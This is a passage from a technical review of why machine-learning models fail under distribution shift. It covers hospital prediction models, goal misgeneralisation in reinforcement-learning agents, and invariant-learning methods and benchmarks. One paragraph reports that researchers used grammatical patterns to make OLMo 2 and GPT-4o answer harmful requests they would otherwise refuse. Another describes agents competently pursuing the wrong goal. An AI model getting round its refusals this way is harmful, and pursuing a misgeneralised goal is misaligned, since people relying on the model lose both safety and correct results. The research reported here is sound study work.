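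*AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* accepts the term "underspecification" but prefers shortcut learning as an explanation of why medical models fail. The two ideas are compatible, since underspecification means that the data do not determine which model training produces, and training may produce one that relies on a shortcut. Because of underspecification, a successful test at another hospital applies only to the model tested. If the developer retrains it with the same code and data, the new copy may behave differently at that hospital and needs its own test.

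### Why clinical models fail between sites

In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, but it failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic system built from one hospital's data could work at others, because diseases varied so much in how common they were and how they appeared. Lasko and colleagues think people should normally expect such failures. They divide the causes into experimental ones, which developers can control, and inherent ones, which come from how hospitals generate data.

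| Cause | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Experimental | The model relies on a pattern that appeared by chance in the training data |
| Information leak | Experimental | Patient numbers reveal which cases came from a mostly positive batch |
| Different definitions | Experimental | Two hospitals use different codes for the same laboratory test |
| Wrong question | Experimental | Doctors use predicted survival in hospital to decide who can go home |
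| Different causes of disease | Inherent | Diet, genes and medicines change how common heart attacks are |
| Local procedures | Inherent | Doctors order a test only when they suspect a problem |

Local procedures are the hardest to deal with because they affect how staff take a measurement, which patients they take it from and when. A powerful model can learn the significance of a particular doctor ordering a test, or of the laboratory running it at a weekend. Lasko and colleagues believe that inherent causes explain many failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured how much each type of cause contributes.

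The findings of *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* fit their view. Models generally did worse at other hospitals, and weighting patients to correct for measured differences helped little. If the models had done worse only because the mix of recorded characteristics differed, weighting should have helped more, at least where the hospitals' patients overlapped.

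Some apparent transport failures exist before a model is moved. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved models that predict death in intensive care between two databases, eICU and MIMIC. When moved from eICU to MIMIC, one model detected only 2 of 33 deaths. A second model predicted death even less often, but it already had this problem on eICU patients.

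Models can also carry over well. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model, developed on 7,239 people at 115 centres, that predicts death among hospital patients with cirrhosis. It scored 0.815 overall in that group and 0.859 among 28,670 American veterans, 96% of whom were men. The original centres were in countries with very different incomes, which may have helped, but one case can't establish that.

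### Whether transport should be the aim

Lasko and colleagues argue against trying to address this problem by removing whatever varies between hospitals, because almost everything in a medical record depends on local practice and removing it all could ruin the model. They also see no reason for a model to ignore such information when experts use it too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

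They propose splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would make predictions from that condition. Researchers have done something similar with eye scans. A system that referred patients to specialists had an error rate of 5.5% on scans from the type of machine it was trained on and 46% on scans from a different type. The first part of the system mapped the layers of tissue. Retraining only that part on the new machine's scans cut the error rate on those scans to 3%.

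That case was unusually favourable because the researchers knew which tissues to map and could label them. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that shapes a hospital record. Lasko and colleagues concede that retraining a whole model at each hospital can be practical and effective. They defend the split mainly because it would separate knowledge about disease from knowledge about hospitals.

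There is a persuasive argument that a hospital with plenty of data does not need a model that works everywhere. But clues specific to one hospital can stop working when it buys a new scanner or changes its admission policy, and some, such as an order for antibiotics, reflect only what doctors already suspect. A small hospital may also have too few cases to train its own model, and then a model trained elsewhere can be the better choice, as in the Swiss and American sepsis comparison.

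### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises with agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward.

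When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since it always depended on the coin, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing it at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

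In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest they opened. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys later outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

These were small networks in simple games, and "goal" describes their behaviour rather than anything the researchers found inside them. An agent's error can still be harder to recognise than a classifier's, because the agent's behaviour looks competent. The error can also do more damage if the agent is capable enough to succeed at the wrong task.

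### Language models and surface features

Meaning and style often go together in the text that language models learn from, so a model can come to rely on wording instead of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its topic. If questions about places usually follow one pattern, a model may come to associate that pattern with geography. It might then answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern. The researchers found this dependence in OLMo 2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. They also used grammatical patterns to get OLMo 2 and GPT-4o to answer harmful requests that the models would otherwise have refused.

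Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested four language models on messages from patients. They changed details that should not affect treatment, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic language. After these changes, the models were 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures may not apply to current ones. In a clinic, patients who write less fluently could get worse advice for the same symptoms, and a test using only neatly written messages would not detect this.

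## Training models to rely on stable relations

A developer who expects a relation in the training data not to hold elsewhere can try to build a model that doesn't rely on it. Most methods for this need either a causal diagram or training data from several domains but, unlike importance weighting, no data from the target.

### Removing a mechanism from a known diagram

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, start from a selection diagram. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from two inputs, chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because smoking also causes heart disease, but the records leave smoking out. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so S points to aspirin:

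```
smoking  →  lung cancer  →  chest pain
smoking  →  aspirin      →  chest pain
S        →  aspirin
```

As with beta blockers in the meningitis example, an ordinary model will depend on local prescribing habits. Leaving aspirin out doesn't fully prevent this, because aspirin also affects chest pain. Holding either aspirin or chest pain fixed opens a path from S to lung cancer, so no set containing either input passes a test like S-admissibility. The only stable choice is to use neither and predict the overall rate of cancer for every patient.

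Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict as if someone outside the system had assigned the aspirin:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on who gets aspirin. Suppose half the patients smoke, and 35% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so the overall rate is 20%. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of those without. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the formula gives

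0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

The true risk for such a patient depends on local prescribing:

| | Smokers on aspirin | Non-smokers on aspirin | True risk | Ordinary model | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 20% | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 50% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Third hospital | 20% | 80% | 43% | 71% | 60% |

The formula is less accurate than the ordinary model at the training hospital and more accurate at the other two, though it is still far from accurate at the third. It still uses aspirin to interpret chest pain. If chest pain occurs in 80% of cancer patients who take no aspirin and in 40% of other patients who take none, a patient who has chest pain and takes no aspirin has only a 33% risk of cancer.

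The general algorithm needs the diagram and training data, which can come from a single domain. It treats every variable that S points to as assigned from outside, then tries each subset of the remaining inputs and checks whether the training data determine the resulting formula. It returns the passing formula with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor the algorithm returns is stable, and that if the algorithm finds none, no stable predictor of this kind exists.

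The algorithm can sometimes produce a formula even when S points to the outcome, but the formula loses important information. If rates of lung cancer also differ between hospitals, the formula has to drop P(cancer). The patient's risk becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%, as though half of all patients had cancer. An analyst with some records from the new hospital would probably do better to estimate the cancer rate there, as in the correction for label shift.

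The diagram also has to be right. Heart disease causes chest pain too, so the diagram arguably needs an arrow from smoking to chest pain. With that arrow, the training data no longer determine how aspirin affects pain, and the algorithm can only return the overall rate of 20%.

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare methods by how much information they discard. Leaving out inputs discards the most. Treating a variable as assigned removes every influence on it, including the stable ones. Calculating what the variable would have been without one influence removes only that influence, but requires assumptions about the form of the equations in addition to the diagram.

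### Searching for stable inputs across several domains

If nobody knows the diagram, data from several domains can partly replace it. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that an outcome keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other parts of the system change. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit one regression of the outcome on it, using the pooled data.
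2. Test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every domain, and reject the subset if they don't.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Report only the inputs that appear in every surviving subset.

If the survivors are {age, kidney function} and {age, blood pressure}, for example, the method reports only age.

Keeping only the inputs common to all surviving subsets limits the risk of including one that isn't a direct cause of the outcome. If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a subset that really is stable, the subset containing exactly the direct causes survives at least 95% of the time. When it does, the inputs common to all survivors must all be direct causes. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the domains, but the differences must not act directly on the outcome. The basic version of the method also assumes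 that no unmeasured factor affects both the outcome and the inputs.

Peters and colleagues applied the method to data from experiments that disabled genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when the experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, which rules out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause, unless some subset without it also passes the test.

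With only one domain, the empty subset always passes, so the method selects no inputs, and very similar domains help only a little. An analyst can split one data set into artificial domains, but only by a variable that the outcome cannot affect. For a model of sepsis, that could be year of admission but not length of stay, which sepsis can change. Another obstacle is that the number of subsets doubles with each added input.

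A list of causes may also predict the outcome poorly. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) run similar tests but, among the subsets of inputs that pass, keep the one that predicts best on validation data. If all the training domains are identical, this method normally keeps every useful input, whereas the method of Peters and colleagues keeps none. The chosen subset may include effects of the outcome if their relation to it was stable in training.

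Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that predicting from a stable subset of the inputs minimises the worst-case error across targets. They assume that the subset's relation to the outcome holds in the target, while everything else may change without limit. For every such target, another has the same outcomes and stable inputs, but its other inputs add no information. A model that uses those other inputs cannot predict better there than the stable predictor, so no model has a lower worst-case error.

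Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data can't show whether the relation will hold in the target. Two subsets of the inputs may both be stable across the training domains even though only one is stable elsewhere. The tests can also miss instability within the training domains. Subbaswamy and colleagues ran the search on simulated data from the lung cancer diagram, with ten training domains. The only stable choice was to use no inputs, but the search kept all the inputs in 70% of 500 runs.

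### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes sense for a table of named inputs but not for an image, where no single pixel has a stable relation to the outcome. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the stable features as well. They look for features Φ, calculated from the image, such that the same classifier w on top of them is the best one in every training domain. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in domain e, the objective is to

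minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every domain e.

This is hard to solve because each constraint contains a separate minimisation problem. In the practical version, Φ produces a single score, w is a number that multiplies the score, and a penalty replaces the constraints:

minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero in a domain if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its error there. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

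Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They reversed a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

A model that relies on colour should be 80% confident in the first training domain and 90% confident in the second. If it is 85% confident in both, its score is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Multiplying that score by 0.80 would reduce the error in the first domain, and multiplying it by 1.27 would reduce the error in the second, so the penalty applies. A model that relies on shape should be 75% confident in both domains, so it can avoid the penalty.

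| | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation greatly reduced the model's reliance on colour, even though no one had specified colour as the problem. The method did require a record of which domain each training image came from, which developers often destroy by shuffling their data before training.

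### When there are too few domains

Two training domains may be enough to expose one unstable feature but not two. Suppose each coloured digit also has a thick or thin border. The border matches the label for 90% of images in the first domain and 80% in the second, while colour matches it for 80% in the first and 90% in the second. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and colour and border are independent among images with the same label.

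A model can count how many of these two features point to the label "5 to 9". When the features agree, they are right 0.72/0.74 = 97% of the time in each domain. When they disagree, the two labels are equally likely in each domain. The count therefore has the same relation to the label in both domains, so invariant risk minimisation does not rule it out. It also gives 85% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape. In a test domain where each feature matches the label only 10% of the time, predictions from the count are right 10% of the time.

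*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. The method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. For non-linear models, the training domains must nearly cover the range of possible domains. Without that coverage, a model can be nearly optimal under the penalised objective and behave almost identically to the invariant predictor in training, but like an ordinary model elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for images, which can have very many unstable features.

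Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee for linear models requires more domains as the model gets larger, though two were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) repeated the coloured-digits experiment with variations, and the practical penalty failed most clearly when colour was stable and shape was not.

Even a perfectly invariant model needs overlap between the training and target domains. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions that together guarantee the best possible predictions in a new domain: the model depends only on the factors that determine the label, it minimises the error in the training domain, and every value of those factors in the target domain also occurs in training. Ignoring colour, for example, gives a model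 no basis for classifying a digit that was absent from training.

Ordinary training may be enough for some tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label photographs by looking at them, the image causes the label. The relation between image and label may then be the same everywhere, so ordinary training has a good chance of learning it. This is less likely when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray, because the X-ray does not cause the result.

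### Guarding against a chosen set of shifts

Distributionally robust training minimises the largest error over a set of distributions that the developer chooses. In the simplest version, these are the training domains. For the coloured digits, this would still favour colour over shape, because colour predicts the label correctly for at least 80% of images in both training domains and shape for only 75%.

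Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest error across the training domains is closely related to minimising some weighted average of their errors. Minimising the largest error therefore protects against mixtures of the training domains, in which colour matches the label for 80% to 90% of images, but not against a domain in which colour matches the label for only 10%.

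The answer can change if the set is widened to include a domain in which colour matches the label for fewer than 75% of images, because shape then has the smaller worst-case error. Some methods guard against every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, and others against shifts in particular variables up to a fixed size. Raising the limit protects against larger shifts but can mean giving up useful inputs. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues covers the extreme case, in which the unstable inputs can change without limit.

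For safety-critical uses, Subbaswamy and colleagues prefer methods that guard against shifts of any size, because nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be. But a method with a limit did well in their own test on real data. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts up to a fixed size, had the lowest or joint lowest error in five of eight tests. The diagram-based method, which has no such limit, had the lowest error in the other three but did worse than ordinary regression in four of the eight. The diagram was a guess, so those poor results could come from errors in the diagram, weaknesses in the method, or both.

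### Bounding the error in the target

A developer may want to know how large a particular model's error could be in a target from which there are no data. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show how to use the training data and a selection diagram to calculate an upper limit on that error, even when they do not determine its exact value.

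In one of their examples, ten yes-or-no causes determine an outcome, except that an unmeasured factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A marker indicates this factor almost perfectly in the two training domains but not in the target. A test result equals the outcome 90% of the time and otherwise equals the marker. Only the causes' frequencies and the marker's mechanism can change between domains. The last column of the table below follows from this description.

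| Inputs | Error in training domains | Error in target | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and marker | 1% and 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Test result only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 10% |

In the worst case, the marker shows the opposite of what it did in training, and the first model is always wrong. The marker can cause errors in the third model only in the 10% of cases where the test result copies it. Of the three models, the one that performs best in the target therefore uses an effect of the outcome and none of its causes. This is consistent with the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which also allows the test's mechanism to change.

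For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues search through all the models that fit what is known. If an input x and an outcome y are both yes-or-no, x has two possible values and y has four possible rules: always yes, always no, the same as x, or the opposite of x. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of value and rule, can therefore represent any causal model of x and y. These probabilities must reproduce the training data, and mechanisms that the diagram marks as shared must be the same in both domains. The limit is the highest target error that these constraints allow.

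With many variables, neural networks replace the list of probabilities, and gradient-based optimisation is used to search for the worst case. If the optimisation doesn't reach the worst case, the reported limit will be too low. Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a procedure to search for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. These methods require a correct diagram, but not the limit on the size of the shift that Felekis and colleagues need for their ranges.

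### Reusing a mechanism with different inputs

Sometimes no set of inputs has a stable relation to the outcome, but the same process produces the outcome in the training data and in the target, using different inputs. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three digits. In training, the outcome is usually the first digit minus the second (keeping only the last digit of the answer). In the target, it is usually the third minus the second. Someone who knows this can train a model to subtract using only the training data, then give it the third digit in place of the first. A similar problem could arise if two hospitals stored the same blood test in different columns.

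If nobody knows which inputs correspond, the method builds a predictor for each possibility (at most 98 with three inputs) and uses a small number of labelled target cases to choose among them. This takes far fewer cases than learning the outcome for all 1,000 combinations of three digits from scratch.

The method can also chain several learned steps. In one experiment, the training data included basic arithmetic operations but not the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. It can be calculated by repeatedly finding the larger number, the smaller number and a remainder. With about 20 examples showing the intermediate steps, the method did almost as well as a version that was given the correct structure. A model trained only on examples of the target task was still clearly worse after 1,000 of them.

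In the theoretical guarantee, doubling the number of steps in a chain requires more than eight times as many target cases to keep the same limit on the extra error. The available operations matter because they determine how many steps are needed. For numbers below 1,000, finding the greatest common divisor takes up to about 3,000 steps with subtraction but only about 30 with remainders. In another experiment, the target's last step was a multiplication that did not occur in the training data, and the method did no better than learning from the target alone.

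These are artificial tasks with discrete variables and no unmeasured confounding. Trying every structure becomes impractical for long chains, and a faster version based on gradient descent achieved only about half the improvement in the greatest common divisor experiment, even with 1,000 target examples.

### What stability costs

A model that ignores an unstable input loses accuracy in domains where that input still predicts the outcome. With the coloured digits, ordinary training was 16.6 percentage points more accurate than invariant risk minimisation in the training domains and 49.8 points less accurate in the test domain. If every future domain resembled either the training domains or the test domain, more than three in four would have to resemble the training domains for ordinary training to be more accurate on average.

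Subbaswamy and colleagues measured this trade-off on the bicycle data, training on one season and testing on the other three. They compared a model using all the weather measurements with one using only humidity and wind speed, the subset that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' search had selected as stable.

| | All inputs | Stable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, training season | 37 | 41 |
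| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of squared errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was more consistent but less accurate on average, even in new seasons. The search for stable inputs also used data from all four seasons, an advantage a developer would not normally have.

Whether a model should rely only on stable relations depends on how much future domains are likely to vary. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a linear case in which the outcome affects one extra input, and the strength of this effect varies at random between domains. If the effect is as likely to be positive as negative, ignoring the input is at least as good on average as using it in a model fitted to the pooled training data. If the effect is usually positive, ignoring the input is sure to help only when the strength of the effect varies enough.

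A developer with a rough idea of how future domains may vary can start with a stable model and add unstable inputs one at a time, as long as each one lowers the average error over simulated future domains. In a simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, this method lowered the average error but raised the worst-case error when they expected little variation.

When labelled cases from the target are available, a model can still use the unstable inputs. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose treating these inputs as missing in the data from other domains, so that the model learns the stable relation from all the domains and the unstable ones from the target alone. They give no guarantee that this will work better than training on the target's data alone.

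## How stable-relation methods compare with ordinary training and broader data

As in the bicycle test, ordinary training has done better in most larger comparisons, even in new domains. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a weakness in the stable-relation methods or in the tests.

### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training a model on several domains and using it in a new one. They had tested these methods with different data, networks and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell which ones worked. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test with seven image-classification tasks and nine training methods, including ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and a form of distributionally robust training. For each task, they held out one domain at a time, trained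 on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. On four standard tasks it also beat the best published scores by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. They used a larger network than most earlier studies and varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. These choices apparently mattered at least as much as the specialised methods.

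They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Developers normally choose the settings that score best on held-out data, but here they have no data from the new domain. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 66.9% with the colours reversed in its original test, but only 10.2% in DomainBed when the researchers chose its settings by accuracy in the training domains. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in those domains, so this rule favours settings that let the model use colour.

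Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, reproduce DomainBed scores for 14 methods, all with settings chosen in this way. The table shows four of these methods. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles.

| Accuracy in the held-out domain | Digits with reversed colours | PACS | OfficeHome |
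|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 10.2% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| Distributionally robust training | 10.0% | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 86.2% | 68.7% |

CORAL, which matches the average and spread of a network's features across domains, did slightly better than ordinary training on the two realistic tasks. None of the 13 specialised methods scored above 10.5% on the reversed colours.

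*WILDS* (2020) moved the comparison to shifts that occur in practice. According to *Wild-Time* (2022), a later benchmark of changes over time, WILDS has ten data sets, with tasks ranging from medical images to satellite pictures and computer code. WILDS includes data on which ordinary models did much worse after the shift and leaves out other real shifts that caused no large drop, so it can't show how often a change of domain does harm. It measures a drop by comparing each model's score in the new domain with a score under familiar conditions. *WILDS* notes that choosing the right comparison is difficult because, for example, a new hospital's patients may simply be harder to diagnose.

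*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods on the public WILDS leaderboard did about as well as ordinary training, the same pattern as on DomainBed. It also reports that its own method, based on causal reasoning, did better on almost all the data sets tested. Earlier methods had also looked good in their inventors' tests, so this result needs independent confirmation.

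### Causes alone against all inputs

DomainBed tested training methods on images, where nobody can list the causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner.

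In one task, the model had to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains were racial groups. Of the 25 inputs, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causes: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" inputs included others such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from treating it with insulin. They classed six inputs, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

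They then trained many kinds of model on each group of inputs, chose the one that was most accurate in the training domains and tested it in a new domain. In all 16 tasks, models using every input were more accurate than models using only causes, in both the training and the new domains. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains. Special methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which could run on only eight of the tasks, typically did no better than standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal inputs.

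A model with four inputs can be expected to be less accurate than one with 25. The more damaging finding is that the causal models' accuracy fell at least as much as the other models' did in a new domain, allowing for the margin of error. But a fall in accuracy is a crude measure of instability. If 12% of people have diabetes in one group and 17% in another, a model that predicts that no one has it will be 88% accurate in the first and 83% in the second, although it relies on no relation that could have changed. The best diabetes models were about 87% to 88% accurate in the familiar domains and about 82% to 84% in the new one, whichever inputs they used, so a difference in diabetes rates may explain much of their drop.

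### The defence of causal methods

Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that a model based on causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other inputs can change without limit. Their simulations confirmed that such a model does better only after a strong shift.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows how strong it has to be. Two causes determine an outcome, apart from some random noise, and the outcome produces two symptoms. Between the training domain and the target, the causes and one symptom shift by the same amount, while the mechanism behind the other symptom stays the same. With the shift measured in standard deviations of the noise, their formulas give these average squared errors in the target:

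| Inputs | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All inputs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all the inputs is better than using only the causes until the shift reaches about 2.4, and better than using the causes and the stable symptom until it reaches about 1.2. If the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tables were moderate, their result is what the theory predicts.

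*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) criticises Nastl and Hardt for choosing inputs without first testing them for stability. In their data, the relation between the outcome and several of the supposed causes changed between domains, while some inputs that were not causes had a stable relation. This is a fair objection to treating the study as a test of stable inputs, which can include effects of the outcome. It is a weaker defence of causal methods in practice, since experts who had consulted the medical literature still failed to pick inputs with a stable relation to the outcome.

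The recorded causes may also be too weak to predict much. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 inputs as definite causes. Their robustness checks showed that misclassifying a single input would not have changed the findings, but these checks do not address the possibility that most of the important causes are missing from the data.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation for the poor results of specialised training methods. Most of them add a penalty to the training error and minimise the two together, which can leave the model with a higher training error than necessary and make it worse everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the training error. This makes sense if several models fit the training data equally well and some are more stable than others. It would not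 help with the coloured digits, where a model has to accept a higher training error to avoid using colour.

There are also reasons to look for causes besides accuracy. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, use stability across domains to find the causes of an outcome, aiming to learn how a disease works and which mechanisms a drug might target. A model that predicts diabetes from high blood pressure, for example, may be accurate but a poor guide to preventing diabetes.

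### When a few labelled cases are available

Most of these comparisons assume that developers have no data from the target, but a hospital can often label a few dozen of its own cases. Kostin and colleagues worked out when causal knowledge still helps in that situation. In their setting, the developer has plenty of training data and candidate sets of inputs, any of which might have a stable relation to the outcome. The developer uses the training data to fit a linear predictor to each set, then uses the labelled target cases to choose among the predictors.

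Let M be the number of candidates, n the number of labelled target cases, and Δ the gap in average squared error on the target between the best candidate and its closest rival. If at least one candidate is good, the developer can reliably match the best one when

Δ > C × log(M) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. A long list of candidates costs little, because going from 8 candidates to 512 only triples the number of labelled cases needed. The number of labelled cases also has to exceed a minimum that grows with the number of inputs.

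When the gap is too small, chance variation in the labelled cases hides it. Kostin and colleagues proved that with two candidates and a gap below roughly 1/n, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better candidate, even with unlimited training data. They left open whether a longer list of candidates requires the extra factor of log(M).

Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases may require a much larger gap, of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1 with 100 cases, compared with 0.01 for their procedure, which works as follows:

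1. Split the labelled target cases in half and fit a new predictor to the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that predictor's. If none is left, use the new predictor.
3. With the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average and discard those too far from it.
4. Repeat the third step until it discards nothing more. If it would discard every remaining candidate, use the one closest to the average.

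The first two steps ensure that the result is never much worse than ignoring the training data and learning from the target alone.

In the example with two symptoms, suppose the developer is choosing between a predictor that uses all the inputs and one that uses only the stable set. Their errors differ by 0.83 after a shift of 3 but by only 0.02 after a shift of 1.3, so the developer needs about 40 times as many labelled cases to tell them apart after the smaller shift. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts, as its defenders say. The impossibility result is also less discouraging in this light, because choosing the wrong predictor does little harm when the two have nearly the same error.

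In Kostin and colleagues' simulations, much of the gain came from the labelled cases. After a large shift, searching all 16 subsets of the four inputs without causal knowledge gave the same error as starting the search from the correct causal diagram. Knowing the diagram made the most difference after medium shifts, when the developer had only four labelled cases. On real gene-activity data, no subset passed the usual test of stability across the training domains, so the researchers had to start from all 512 possible subsets. The theory covers only linear predictors, and it is unclear how well the thresholds would apply to a large neural network.

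### Accuracy on familiar and new data

Ordinary training may be hard to beat because the models that do best on familiar data usually do best on new data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on new data rose closely with accuracy on familiar data, and the pattern held across different model designs, training settings, amounts of training data and training times.

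Models can follow this pattern and still lose a lot of accuracy in a new domain. If one model falls from 80% to 60% and another from 90% to 75%, the second is still the better choice. Where the pattern holds, a developer can improve performance in new domains by improving ordinary accuracy, without knowing what will change.

Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of small photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. A hospital choosing between diagnostic models therefore shouldn't assume that the one with the best published score will also perform best on its own patients.

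With the coloured digits, higher training accuracy can go with lower test accuracy, because relying on colour raises accuracy in training and lowers it in the test domain. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark can test whether a method avoids shortcuts only if the shortcuts reverse or become much less informative in the new domain. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between training and test accuracy. On a benchmark that does, a model can rank well while relying on shortcuts, and removing them improves a method's ranking little or not at all.

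This criticism weakens the case against stable-relation methods, because many standard benchmarks may not contain the problem these methods are meant to solve. But it doesn't show that the methods work, and most of them also failed on the reversed colours. A developer still has to judge whether a shortcut is likely to reverse in practice. The link between asthma and low predicted risk could easily reverse at another hospital, but such reversals may be uncommon in photographs of everyday objects.

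### Broader training data

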